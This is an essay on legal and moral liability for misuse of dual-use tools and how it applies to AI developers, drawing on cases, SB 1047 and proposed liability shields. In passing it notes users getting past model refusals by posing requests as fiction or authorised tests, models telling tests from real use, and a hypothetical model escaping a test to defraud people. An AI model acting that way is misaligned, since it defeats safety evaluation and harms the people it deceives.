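# When makers answer for the misuse of dual-use tools, and how far the rule extends to AI

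## The rule that makers do not answer for misuse, and the terms needed to judge it

The toolmaker principle is the rule that whoever makes a thing with legitimate uses is not responsible when somebody else misuses it. The name is not a legal term. If a customer drives a new car badly and hits a cyclist, hardly anyone thinks the dealer should pay. If a gun shop sells a pistol to an adult who may lawfully own one, and the buyer robs a bank with it, most people blame the robber.

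Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and people who defend them, now reason the same way about AI models, which are dual-use because the same model serves legitimate and harmful ends. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in a 2024 post that liability should attach to particular applications of a technology, not to the underlying model. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) cites that post as a sign that some in the industry think developers should owe nothing for misuse, and he calls the position indefensible. Both sides can draw some support from the standard examples, because the legal authority behind those examples is narrower than the principle that makers do not answer for misuse.

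### Cars, guns and section 19

The nearest thing to an official statement is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue, and the Restatement is a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It does not bind courts, though judges often follow it. (The Institute approved a separate project on AI, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2024.)

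Section 19 concerns people whose conduct makes somebody else's wrongdoing possible. Comment h, one of the drafters' notes to it, deals with ordinary commerce, and Ramakrishnan quotes it at length. An effective roadside billboard will distract some drivers, and the drafters want a judge to decide, before any jury hears the case, whether its owner owed other motorists a duty. They describe the retail sale of cars and firearms as traditionally "socially acceptable". Some buyers will foreseeably drive irresponsibly or use a gun for improper purposes, but the drafters would find it "troublesome" simply to start sending juries every claim that a shop should have screened its customers better. Judges should first consider the policy implications when deciding whether the shop owed a duty. Courts that did so have ruled, for example, that a car dealer need not check whether a customer has a valid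 driving licence.

That is much less than the toolmaker principle. The comment covers shops but doesn't mention factories, and it rests on the social standing of particular trades. It gives judges a test for screening cases, and a seller who passes it wins the lawsuit but may still have done wrong. Section 19 itself even weighs against that principle, since under its text conduct can be careless insofar as it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else.

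Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, think section 19 misdescribes the law. Read together with neighbouring sections, they argue, it creates a general duty to take care not to raise the risk that one stranger will wrong another. A person who cosigns a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could then owe damages to anyone the friend runs into. But courts reject such claims, including suits against insurers who covered bad drivers, a car manufacturer that did not tell its dealers to refuse incompetent buyers, and mobile phone companies. In a phone case, an Indiana court wrote, "It is the driver's responsibility to drive with due care." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies relied on the same line of cases in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America* to argue that foreseeing a crime does not by itself create a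 duty to protect people from it.

This dispute among specialists matters a lot for AI because it determines which side must make the case. If the normal rule is that nobody answers for a stranger's wrong, AI developers are protected by default and their critics must find an exception. If protection is instead a concession to trades that society has long accepted, AI developers must justify it on policy grounds, because their industry is only a few years old.

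Someone who lends a car or a gun to a person they know to be unfit to use it can be liable for the resulting harm, under a doctrine called negligent entrustment. Most states that have considered the question refuse to apply the doctrine to an outright sale, whatever the seller knew about the buyer. Goldberg and Zipursky explain the difference by the lender's continuing power to permit or forbid the use, which a seller has given up.

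### Three claims in one

People who invoke the toolmaker principle tend to run together three claims:

- The maker is not to blame for the legitimate uses of the product.
- The maker is not to blame for its misuse.
- The maker is not liable for its misuse.

Hardly anybody disputes that makers and sellers should not be punished for legitimate uses of their products, such as driving a car to work. Yet this claim gives the principle much of its persuasive force. A speaker lists the good that cars do, which shows that selling them is worthwhile on the whole, and then concludes that the seller owes nothing to the injured cyclist. That conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the list, because sellers in a worthwhile trade can still owe precautions or compensation to the people it harms.

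A maker is culpable for misuse if it deserves moral blame for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay damages or, in criminal law, to undergo punishment. Either can exist without the other. A firm that blasts rock with every possible precaution and still breaks a neighbour's windows has to pay for them, though it did nothing wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky cite an Illinois father who cosigned his son's car loan. The state's supreme court refused to hold him liable for entrusting the car, even assuming he knew his son drove carelessly, though plenty of people would blame him a little. When Congress shielded the gun industry from many suits by statute in 2005, it did not change how culpable gun makers were.

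So a court victory for gun makers is weak evidence that they behave well, and an AI developer may behave badly without anyone being able to sue it. Goldberg and Zipursky confine their argument to tort and treat the scope of people's moral duties not to enable wrongdoing as a separate question.

### The legal vocabulary

In a civil case an injured party sues, usually for money, while in a criminal case the state prosecutes and seeks punishment. One event can lead to both. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* gives the example of a driver who is guilty of a crime and also liable in negligence to the people he hurt. A civil plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Lawyers often interpret the civil standard as a likelihood above fifty percent (Robertson, 2009). Most disputes about makers are civil, because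 serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, and a maker who did not know of the criminal seldom has one.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that the plaintiff must prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is of a kind that courts recognise. Under comment h, the judge decides whether there was a duty. If the dealer owed the cyclist no duty, the case ends before anyone considers whether the dealer was careless.

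To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough, as a matter of public policy, for the defendant to pay. Misuse complicates the second requirement because it is an intervening act, meaning a later, free and informed act by another person, which may relieve the first person of responsibility. Courts once gave such acts great weight, for reasons that philosophers still defend. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the modern trend is that misuse relieves the maker only if the maker could not have foreseen it. They add that AI companies will find it hard to call misuse unforeseeable after warning the public about it themselves. But they also call foreseeability pliable, and some courts have protected gun makers even from claims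 over misuse that anyone could foresee. American states may well end up with different rules for AI.

Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a neighbour whose dynamite sends rubble onto you or whose pet tiger bites your hand off. Courts reserve this rule for what they call abnormally dangerous activities, and they have generally refused to extend it to people who merely sell dangerous things. A Restatement comment quoted by Ramakrishnan gives the reason that "it is not the sale of guns itself that is dangerous". Products liability, the body of law on defective products, combines strict rules with others that closely resemble negligence. Whether it covers AI is unsettled, because courts have traditionally applied it to products and not to services. Sharkey (2024), in *Products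 Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that distinction suits AI badly.

Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. An older Restatement applies it to a person who knows that another is committing a wrong and gives substantial help or encouragement. Inducement is the clearest form. A shop that advertises lockpicks to burglars takes part in their wrongdoing, which it would not do merely by selling lockpicks.

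### How a foundation model reaches its users

Designers choose each part of a car or a pistol, but a foundation model, meaning an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, consists of a vast quantity of numbers set by an algorithm. These numbers, called weights or parameters, turn an input into an output. According to Ramakrishnan, the developer starts with more or less random numbers and a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The algorithm repeatedly feeds in the start of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The resulting model predicts text well, but nobody can tell from the numbers what else it can do.

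An AI developer has to run experiments to find out whether its model has dangerous capabilities, and these tests are fallible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Gun makers already know that a gun can kill. Drug companies are a closer comparison, since some of a drug's risks appear only after a large and varied population has taken it.

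The developer then trains the model further for particular skills. It may show the model examples of good answers, or let the model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check and reinforce the patterns of reasoning that led to correct ones. Ramakrishnan credits the second method with most of the recent leap in programming and mathematics. This stage does resemble the design of cars and guns. An engineer who makes an engine more powerful or a rifle more accurate also chooses a capability, and can foresee that some buyers will abuse it.

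The same methods shape a model's disposition, which is what it tends to do when asked, as distinct from its capability, which is what it is able to do. Cars and guns have no disposition in this sense. A developer can train a model to explain how a poison works but decline to help someone administer it. Cars can have speed limiters and guns can have locks, but a gun lock works the same way for a hunter and a murderer who both hold the key, whatever they say they are about to do. Users do get around refusals by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorised test, so developers add other safeguards, such as filters, identity checks and monitoring after release. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering as defence-in-depth.

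The analogy with a shop is weakest on supply. Most leading models are hosted, meaning that the model stays on computers the developer controls and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can monitor requests, block some of them, cut off a customer and alter the model at any time. A car dealer has no such control over a car after selling it. In this respect a hosted model looks more like a car that its owner lends out, the case where courts have been most willing to find a duty.

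With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer loses control of the model, as a seller loses control of a gun, and cannot take it back. Unlike a sold gun, the model can be copied without limit anywhere in the world, and a user with modest technical skill can train the safeguards out of it. Some arrangements fall in between. In 2026 Anthropic gave a powerful model first to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, and OpenAI offers ways to verify users who want its models for high-risk security work. This is similar to a gun shop checking its customers.

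### One model, a defender and a thief

Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A security engineer at a hospital runs it on the program that controls the hospital's equipment, finds a flaw and repairs it that afternoon. A thief runs the same model on the same program, finds the same flaw, and uses it to break into a second hospital that has not yet made the repair. The thief steals what is worth stealing and wrecks the machines on the way out. (The wrecked machines matter legally, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial loss.)

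The example is invented but plausible. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it withheld the model from the public because of the hacking risk. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks.

An engineer and a thief may both use a model to find the same software flaw, and their uses differ only when the engineer writes a repair and the thief breaks in. The engineer has done nothing wrong, and the thief is plainly to blame. Whether the developer is also responsible depends on the facts, including whether it deliberately trained the model to find flaws or the skill came with general programming ability, and whether it hosts the model or has published the weights. If the thief would have found the flaw that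 same night with another program, a negligence claim against the developer fails on the but-for test, however careless the developer was.

Five views compete over what the developer answers for:

- On the view that responsibility lies with the user, the thief chose freely to break in, so the break-in is the thief's doing and not the developer's.
- On the view that makers answer only for misuse they intend, the developer is responsible if it built or promoted the model for break-ins, and otherwise not, even if it knew that some would happen.
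- On the view that makers must guard against foreseeable misuse, the developer owes the hospital reasonable precautions against thieves and answers for the break-ins those precautions would have stopped.
- On the view that makers should pay for severe misuse however careful they were, the developer pays once the damage is grave enough, because it created the danger and others bore it.
- On the view that an AI service is not a tool, a developer that hosts the model is itself doing work for the thief, and the comparison with a seller of cars or guns fails from the start.

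## The view that responsibility lies with the user

People who think responsibility lies with the user believe the thief's own choices settle the matter. Nobody made him break into the second hospital. He knew what he was doing, could have stopped at any point, and could have used the same model to repair the flaw instead. They see the developer's contribution as a background condition of the crime, like the electricity that ran the thief's computer.

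### A free choice as a new beginning

The best-known defence of this idea comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Suppose one person creates a dangerous situation and a second person exploits it. Hart and Honoré say that the law normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility for the result if the second acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, and the two are not working together. The rule therefore does not protect the first person if the second acted under threat, was deceived by the first about the facts, or was a partner in the crime.

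The rule rests on the idea that adults choose their own actions. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams argued that urging someone to act may make the act much more likely, but does not cause it in the way that a stove causes water to boil.

British judges went far in placing responsibility on the user in *R v Kennedy*. Simon Kennedy sold a prepared dose of heroin to a man named Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. In 2004 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal because a ruling in a similar case had held that the fatal act was the self-injection. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, but in 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed it. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the buyer freely injects the drug and dies,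 the judges answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." A later judgment published by the National Archives quotes this answer as clear and simple.

The Kennedy ruling goes further than the toolmaker principle, because Kennedy could point to no legitimate use for what he supplied, and supplying it was itself a crime. If even he did not cause his customer's death, it seems odd to say that a company caused a burglary by selling lawful software.

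But the man who made the choice, Bosque, was also the one who died, and much of the decision's appeal rests on the idea that an adult may take risks with his own body. The patients at the second hospital made no such choice. *Kennedy* was also a homicide prosecution. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, argues that the conditions for causing harm through somebody else's act rest partly on moral argument and may rightly differ between crime and tort. Kennedy's acquittal is therefore weak evidence about whether a careless supplier should compensate a stranger. Some criminal lawyers are unhappy with the decision even as criminal law. Cherkassky finds the courts' treatment of causation in *Kennedy* and two similar cases "particularly inconsistent".

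Hart and Honoré applied their idea to harm done to third parties, and they hesitated to say that someone who sells a killer his gun straightforwardly causes the killing. John Gardner's encyclopedia entry, also called *Causation in the Law*, shows that this is awkward for them, because their own general test counts a fact as a causal contribution if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The gun sale passes that test even if the killer had another gun at home. The model's discovery of the flaw also passes, even if the thief had a second program that would have found the same flaw. The ordinary but-for test would clear the developer in that case. Hart and Honoré therefore have to accept that the seller contributed to the killing, and say that the killer's choice changes what kind of contribution it was. Lawyers still disagree about whether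 that is a point about causation or a moral judgement in causal language.

Some defenders of makers instead argue from the nature of the product. In a 2014 essay titled after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill", the philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the thesis that technology is value-neutral. He holds that artefacts neither have nor contain values, and that people show their values in what they do with things.

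Pitt's thesis that tools have no values, if true, shows only that the tools themselves are not to blame. A man who hands a pistol to a furious drunk does have values, and he can still be blamed for handing it over. The thesis is also harder to apply to AI, because developers train models to refuse some requests and grant others, and those refusals reflect somebody's judgement about what is harmful. Pitt could reply that the values are still the developer's. That would preserve the thesis, but it would also give the developer a larger part in what happens.

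### Why a deliberate wrong does not always clear the first person

*Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970) arose after three officers took a party of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour with orders to keep them under control. The officers went to bed, and seven of the offenders escaped in the night, took a yacht and ran it into another, which they then boarded and damaged further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from custody before. The owners of the second yacht sued the government department responsible for the officers. The House of Lords had to assume that the alleged facts were true, and a majority held that the officers owed the owners a duty of care.

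The government's lawyers argued that nobody answers for the wrong of another adult who is not his servant, which is close to the user view. Lord Reid replied that the owners were suing over the officers' own carelessness, which the officers knew would probably lead to damage of this kind, and were not asking them to answer for the trainees. Under his demanding test, the first person is liable only if the later human act was "something very likely to happen", not merely foreseeable. A man who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but nobody would call a win the natural and probable result of buying it. If the act was that likely, Lord Reid thought it made no difference whether it was innocent or criminal.

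The lottery is an uncomfortable comparison for AI developers. Lord Reid considered the buyer's chance of winning, but he also remarked that some competitor must win, so the organiser can be certain of a winner. A developer with many millions of users can likewise be almost certain that some customer will be a thief, even though any given customer is very unlikely to be one. *Dorset Yacht* does not settle which probability counts, because the officers had only a few particular young men to watch. Car makers can also be almost certain that some customers will drive badly, yet courts do not hold them liable for it, so the near-certainty that somebody will misuse a product cannot be enough by itself to make its maker liable.

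Later judges struggled with Lord Reid's test. *Third Party Intervention in Tort*, a 1986 article in the Canterbury Law Review, collects the cases, which at first look haphazard:

- A London council's contractor burst a water main, the damaged house stood empty, and squatters wrecked it. The council did not have to pay for the squatters' damage.
- The same council left a flat unlocked. Thieves got in, knocked a hole through the basement wall and stole more than 700 garments from the business next door. The council owed no duty.
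- A Canadian grain company left a shed of poisonous chemicals unlocked. Boys took a canister, thinking it was a stink bomb, and left it in a man's car. The company was liable.
- A decorator left a client's front door unlocked, and was liable for the burglary.

According to the article, courts seldom make people pay for merely failing to stop a stranger from causing harm. They look for something more, such as control over the wrongdoer, a promise to take care, or custody of an especially dangerous thing. If the defendant acted carelessly, rather than just failing to act, the claimant does not need this extra element, and the stranger's wrong can form part of the damage.

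Defenders of AI developers describe the hospital case as a failure to stop a thief, while critics describe it as supplying the thief with what he used. Both descriptions are accurate, so courts are likely to disagree. The moral argument gives developers a presumption in their favour, a fairly strong one in criminal law, but it does not exempt them from liability for negligence.

### Error is cheap to prevent and malice is not

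The economic argument for the user view leaves causation aside and asks who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Responsibility for honest mistakes often lies with the maker. Pilots of some American wartime bombers kept retracting the landing gear after touchdown because its lever looked just like the flap lever beside it. A small rubber wheel fixed to the gear lever solved the problem. This one change spared every later pilot the effort of remembering which lever was which, and over thousands of flights that effort would have added up to far more than the price of the rubber.

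The rubber wheel would not stop a pilot who wants to wreck the aircraft. Nearly anything else the factory could add would also fail, because the pilot can study each obstacle and find a way around it long after the designer has finished work. The pilot, however, could prevent the crash simply by not causing it. On this reasoning, makers should answer for designs that invite mistakes, and users should answer for the harm they cause deliberately. The victim may also be better placed than the maker to prevent harm. It is easier to keep an heirloom in a safe than to design a backpack that cannot carry stolen heirlooms.

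The argument is a good one about backpacks. But its most striking premise, that the wrongdoer can avoid the harm with no effort, supports it less than it appears to, because the wrongdoer is the one person involved who does not want to avoid the harm. Prison deters some thieves, but others are abroad, anonymous or broke. Among those who would like to prevent the break-in, the one who could do so most easily may be the hospital, which could have installed the repair sooner, or the developer.

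The other premise is that the designer has to defeat the attacker in advance. This is true of cars and open weights but not of a hosted model, because its developer keeps control of it and can respond during an attack. Much depends on how well developers can tell an attacker from an honest engineer, which is a technical question. But if a particular filter costs little and stops many attacks, an argument based on low cost supports requiring it.

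### Ng's electric motor and California's SB 1047

The best-known version of the user view for AI came from the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most expensive AI models. According to a California State Assembly summary, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, with outside auditors checking. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Brookings pointed out that the bill imposed duties only on companies spending very large sums on computing power, so small start-ups and academics were exempt.

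Ng attacked the bill in a letter to his readers, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). He wrote that an electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb containing one is an application, meaning a specific product built for a specific need. If motor makers were liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. The world might have fewer guided bombs, but it would lose blenders and dialysis machines too. Inspecting a motor cannot show whether a blender is safe, and Ng thinks inspecting an AI model likewise cannot show whether its applications are safe. He objected in particular that a developer might be liable if somebody used its model to do, say, $500 million of damage, because no developer could guarantee to prevent that.

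The law Ng imagines for motors is much harsher than SB 1047. The policy researcher Dean Ball, who also criticizes the bill, describes it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as a negligence scheme, under which a developer who met the standard of care would owe nothing. Ng, however, was writing about an earlier draft. Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, lamented that late amendments had removed the requirement that developers provide "reasonable assurance," along with the state's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe. Ng's complaint that nobody can guarantee safety was a stronger objection to the draft he read than to the bill the legislature passed.

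Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, though he agreed with its author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss describe SB 53, a later California law on the same kind of AI model, as an outgrowth of that bill.

The motor analogy has outlasted SB 1047, but it does not protect all AI developers equally. A motor reaches the public inside a product that another company designed, and an injured customer can sue that company. A person who types a request into a chatbot deals directly with the developer, and by Ng's own definition the chatbot is an application. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a paper from the research company Answer.AI that also criticized SB 1047, draws a more exact line between releasing a model, which means making its weights and code available, and deploying it, which means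 running a system that uses them, including a paid service that other programs connect to. Under this distinction, a company that only publishes weights is like a motor maker, while a company that hosts its own chatbot makes both the motor and the finished product.

Ng's argument therefore protects the publishers of open weights, whom he was most worried about, but leaves the large hosted services exposed. Even for open weights, the argument has a gap. When the thief downloads a model and runs it himself, he is the maker of the application, so the hospital has no separate application company to sue.

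### Ball's bargain

Ball accepts that liability law has a large role in how businesses use AI, but he objects to using it to police what strangers do with a developer's model. He argues that AI is becoming a platform on which nearly everything else will run, like electricity or the telephone network. Thousands of people defrauded by a swindler over the phone cannot sue the phone company. Making such a company pay for all misuse would be like charging it for the harms of society as a whole.

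Ball imagines that humans are still apes, without higher thought, and that one of them finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. She fences it off and sells the water. Ball argues that she surely should not be liable for everything anyone ever does with human intelligence. He adds that foreseeability would not help limit her liability, because intelligence lies behind every human act.

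His practical complaints are easier to test. He reports that roughly half the money paid out in American tort cases goes to lawyers and administration, whereas a federal scheme for vaccine injuries gets an estimated 85 percent to the victims. Claimants also pursue whoever is richest. When a Chinese start-up released an AI agent called Manus, built partly on a model from the American developer Anthropic, the easiest target for anyone it harmed would have been Anthropic, regardless of its conduct. Judges and juries with no expertise would also set the first safety standards, basing them on individual and often unusual cases.

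So Ball proposes a trade. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to join one. The body would audit each member every year. A certified developer would then be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, with these limits:

- A developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses the immunity.
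- The private body can withdraw it for breaking the standards.
- If the government revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, which is meant to stop companies flocking to the laxest one.
- The developer stays liable for its own use of a model, for example if a model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, and under other statutes such as consumer protection law.

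Ball would also consider capping the immunity, perhaps at $500 million of property damage. Above the cap, a court might merely presume that the developer took reasonable care, or give the developer no protection.

Ball would still hold makers partly responsible for misuse. He remarks that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in America, so their immunity came with obligations, and he wants AI developers to accept obligations too. Victims like the second hospital would lose out. If a certified developer were careless, but not grossly so, the hospital could recover nothing from it, and the thief is unlikely to have the money. In exchange, the public would get inspections before anything went wrong.

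The spring example is less persuasive than the audits. Critics of AI developers usually want them to pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, not for everything ever done with intelligence. The case would be harder if the woman at the spring could see what each customer did after drinking and could turn off the supply.

### Bills that would shield developers

Two American bills have since proposed broadly similar protection for developers, on easier terms. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* explains that it would protect developers from civil suits over their AI's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses the AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish what the system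 was trained on, what it is for and where it fails. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* adds that developers would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a new serious failure, and that reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection. The bill attracted no cosponsors and was still in committee in mid-2026.

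The RISE Act addresses error rather than deliberate misuse, on the premise that a trained user, such as a doctor, should catch the machine's mistakes. That may be sensible, but it conflicts with the economic argument for holding users responsible, under which makers should design their products to prevent honest mistakes.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would go further, freeing the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $100 million of computing. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it, PPC Land reported. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists the harms as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, the destruction of property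 worth $1 billion or more, or the use of AI by someone to build a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, it could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency, and the Act would lapse if the federal government passed overlapping rules.

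Ball would consider weakening the immunity once the damage passes a threshold, while SB 3444 grants immunity only above one. Under SB 3444, a developer could be sued for negligence if its ordinary carelessness helped to kill five people, but not if it helped to kill five hundred. Neither the moral nor the economic argument appears to support that difference. The best defence is probably that a single enormous judgment could destroy a company, but that is a reason to limit damages or require insurance, and it applies whether or not a user was at fault.

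SB 3444 had little support outside the AI industry, and not everyone in the industry backed it. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require published safety plans and incident reports. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and in April 2026 it was still in a Senate committee. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes an opponent, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, citing a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor describes the poll question, it left out the exemption's conditions, so opposition to this bill is probably lower.

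### A user who brings only the intention

In all the standard examples, the user does most of what the misuse requires. The bank robber picks the bank, plans the escape and holds the gun. The gun adds force to a crime that he designed and carries out, so it is natural to call the crime his.

A thief who freely chooses to use a model for a crime is guilty whether he is an expert or a novice, but the case for clearing the developer is weaker if he is a novice. An experienced hacker who uses the model to read code faster might have managed without it, so the but-for test may protect the developer. A thief who has never written a line of code could have done nothing without the model. He tells it that he wants money from a hospital, and it finds the flaw, writes the program that exploits it, identifies the valuable records and drafts the ransom demand.

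The novice is also less informed. If the program wrecks the hospital's machines as it exits, and he neither asked for nor expected that, he did not deliberately wreck them. Hart and Honoré's rule clears the first person of responsibility for what the second knowingly chooses to do, but in this case no person chose the damage.

Most people who might want to steal from a hospital by computer don't know how, which protects hospitals. A product that supplies the skill removes that protection for everyone at once. Ball writes that if AI agents can commit 10,000 frauds in a day, a system that only pursues users leaves the police chasing each one while the developer has little reason to prevent any. He calls it unjust to leave that whole burden with the government and the taxpayer.

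Those who hold the user responsible can reply that teaching has always spread dangerous skills. Chemistry teachers do not answer for poisoners, and a model that teaches a novice thief also teaches a novice engineer at a small hospital with no security team. This reply is strong for a model that explains things, because a chemistry student still has to choose, obtain, mix and use the poison. It is much weaker for a model that carries out the steps, since few people would excuse a chemistry teacher who mixed the poison at a student's request.

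## The view that makers answer only for misuse they intend

On the view that makers answer only for misuse they intend, a maker shares responsibility for a crime if it set out to bring the crime about, but not if it merely knew that some customers would commit crimes. A chemistry teacher who mixes a poison at a student's request would share responsibility for the resulting death if she wanted the victim dead, but not if she only knew what the poison was for.

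This view is close to the American law of secondary liability. Since 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court has heard attempts to hold suppliers of sugar, morphine, video recorders, social media, guns and internet connections responsible for their customers' wrongs, and not every supplier has won.

### Sugar and morphine

In 1937 and 1938 about twenty-two illegal stills were running within fifty miles of Utica, New York. Local wholesalers sold the distillers sugar, yeast and five-gallon cans. One wholesaler, Joseph Falcone, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in about six months, far more than he handled before the stills opened or after the police raided them. Another refused to give a distiller credit, saying, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky." A jury convicted five suppliers of conspiring with the distillers.

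In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, assumed that the suppliers knew where their goods were going. It still threw out the convictions, holding that a person who sells innocent goods does not become a conspirator just by knowing that the buyer will commit a crime with them. Several other appeals courts had ruled the opposite way during Prohibition.

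The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Falcone* (1940), ruled for the suppliers on a narrower ground. Prosecutors had charged them with joining a conspiracy among the distillers, but no evidence showed that they knew of it. The government did not argue that knowingly supplying a lone distiller would be conspiracy. The decision is therefore a weaker authority for sellers than it appears.

The 1943 ruling against Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler, is an example. The company supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine, and he was passing them on to addicts and dealers. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that convicted doctors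 were buying from it. About 27 percent of the 204 doctors convicted were its customers, though the country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers. Direct Sales stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets but kept offering discounts on smaller bulk lots. It attached a red sticker to one letter to Tate, suggesting that he anticipate his future needs and take advantage of the discounts.

Direct Sales argued that *Falcone* protected anyone who made lawful sales, whatever the buyer did next. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that *Falcone* created "no such sweeping insulation for sellers to known illicit users" and upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. The Court did not hold that knowledge was enough, and in a footnote it allowed that a seller might keep supplying a buyer it knew to be a criminal without becoming a conspirator if it did nothing to stimulate the purchases. Direct Sales had stimulated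 Tate's purchases and was making profits that it knew could come only from his illegal trade.

The nature of the goods also mattered. Grocers, bakers and households all buy sugar, so a large order proves little about the buyer's purpose. Morphine was tightly restricted by law, and discounts do not increase the number of patients who need it, so a village doctor's order for thousands of tablets a month shows the seller that they are not all for legitimate patients. The Court likewise distinguished hunting rifles from machine guns, and took the "normal private market" for machine guns to be gangsters. The more dangerous and restricted the article, the less additional evidence a court needs to find that the seller knew of the misuse, and knowledge is the first step towards proving intent.

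The footnote is hard to accept as a moral rule. If Direct Sales had sent Tate the same tablets at full price with no stickers, it might have escaped conviction, but few people would call it blameless.

### The video recorder

Sony's Betamax was the first video recorder for home use. Universal and Disney sued, arguing that owners infringed copyright when they taped broadcasts, and that Sony was liable for supplying the means. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reports that the justices first voted five to four against Sony. They then had the case reargued, Justice O'Connor changed her mind, and in January 1984 the Court ruled five to four for Sony in *Sony v Universal*. Americans owned about 800,000 recorders at the time of the trial, and by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Sony and its competitors had sold some ten million.

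The majority held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement, the copyright version of secondary liability, if the product is capable of substantial lawful use. People mainly used the Betamax for time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch later. Some copyright owners had no objection to this, including the four big sports leagues and the children's television host Mr. Rogers, who all testified. The majority also held that time-shifting was lawful even without the owner's permission.

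The justices borrowed this rule from patent law, which protects people who sell ordinary articles of commerce that someone could use in an infringing machine. If an article is useful only for infringement, its seller must expect infringement, and the public loses nothing if a court presumes that he intended it. But when the article also has a real lawful use, the presumption is unfair to the seller and harms honest buyers. The case supports the toolmaker principle, though it covers only copyright and only sellers against whom there is no other evidence of intent.

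### Grokster and the customers it wanted

Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, later gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician hired by the film studios found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The companies pointed to the rest, which included works by Shakespeare and recordings by musicians who wanted the exposure. An appeals court agreed that *Sony* protected the companies.

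In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Souter wrote (full opinion on FindLaw) that *Sony* bars courts from presuming bad intent merely because of what a product can do, but does not require them to ignore evidence of actual intent. Anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, however many lawful uses the device has.

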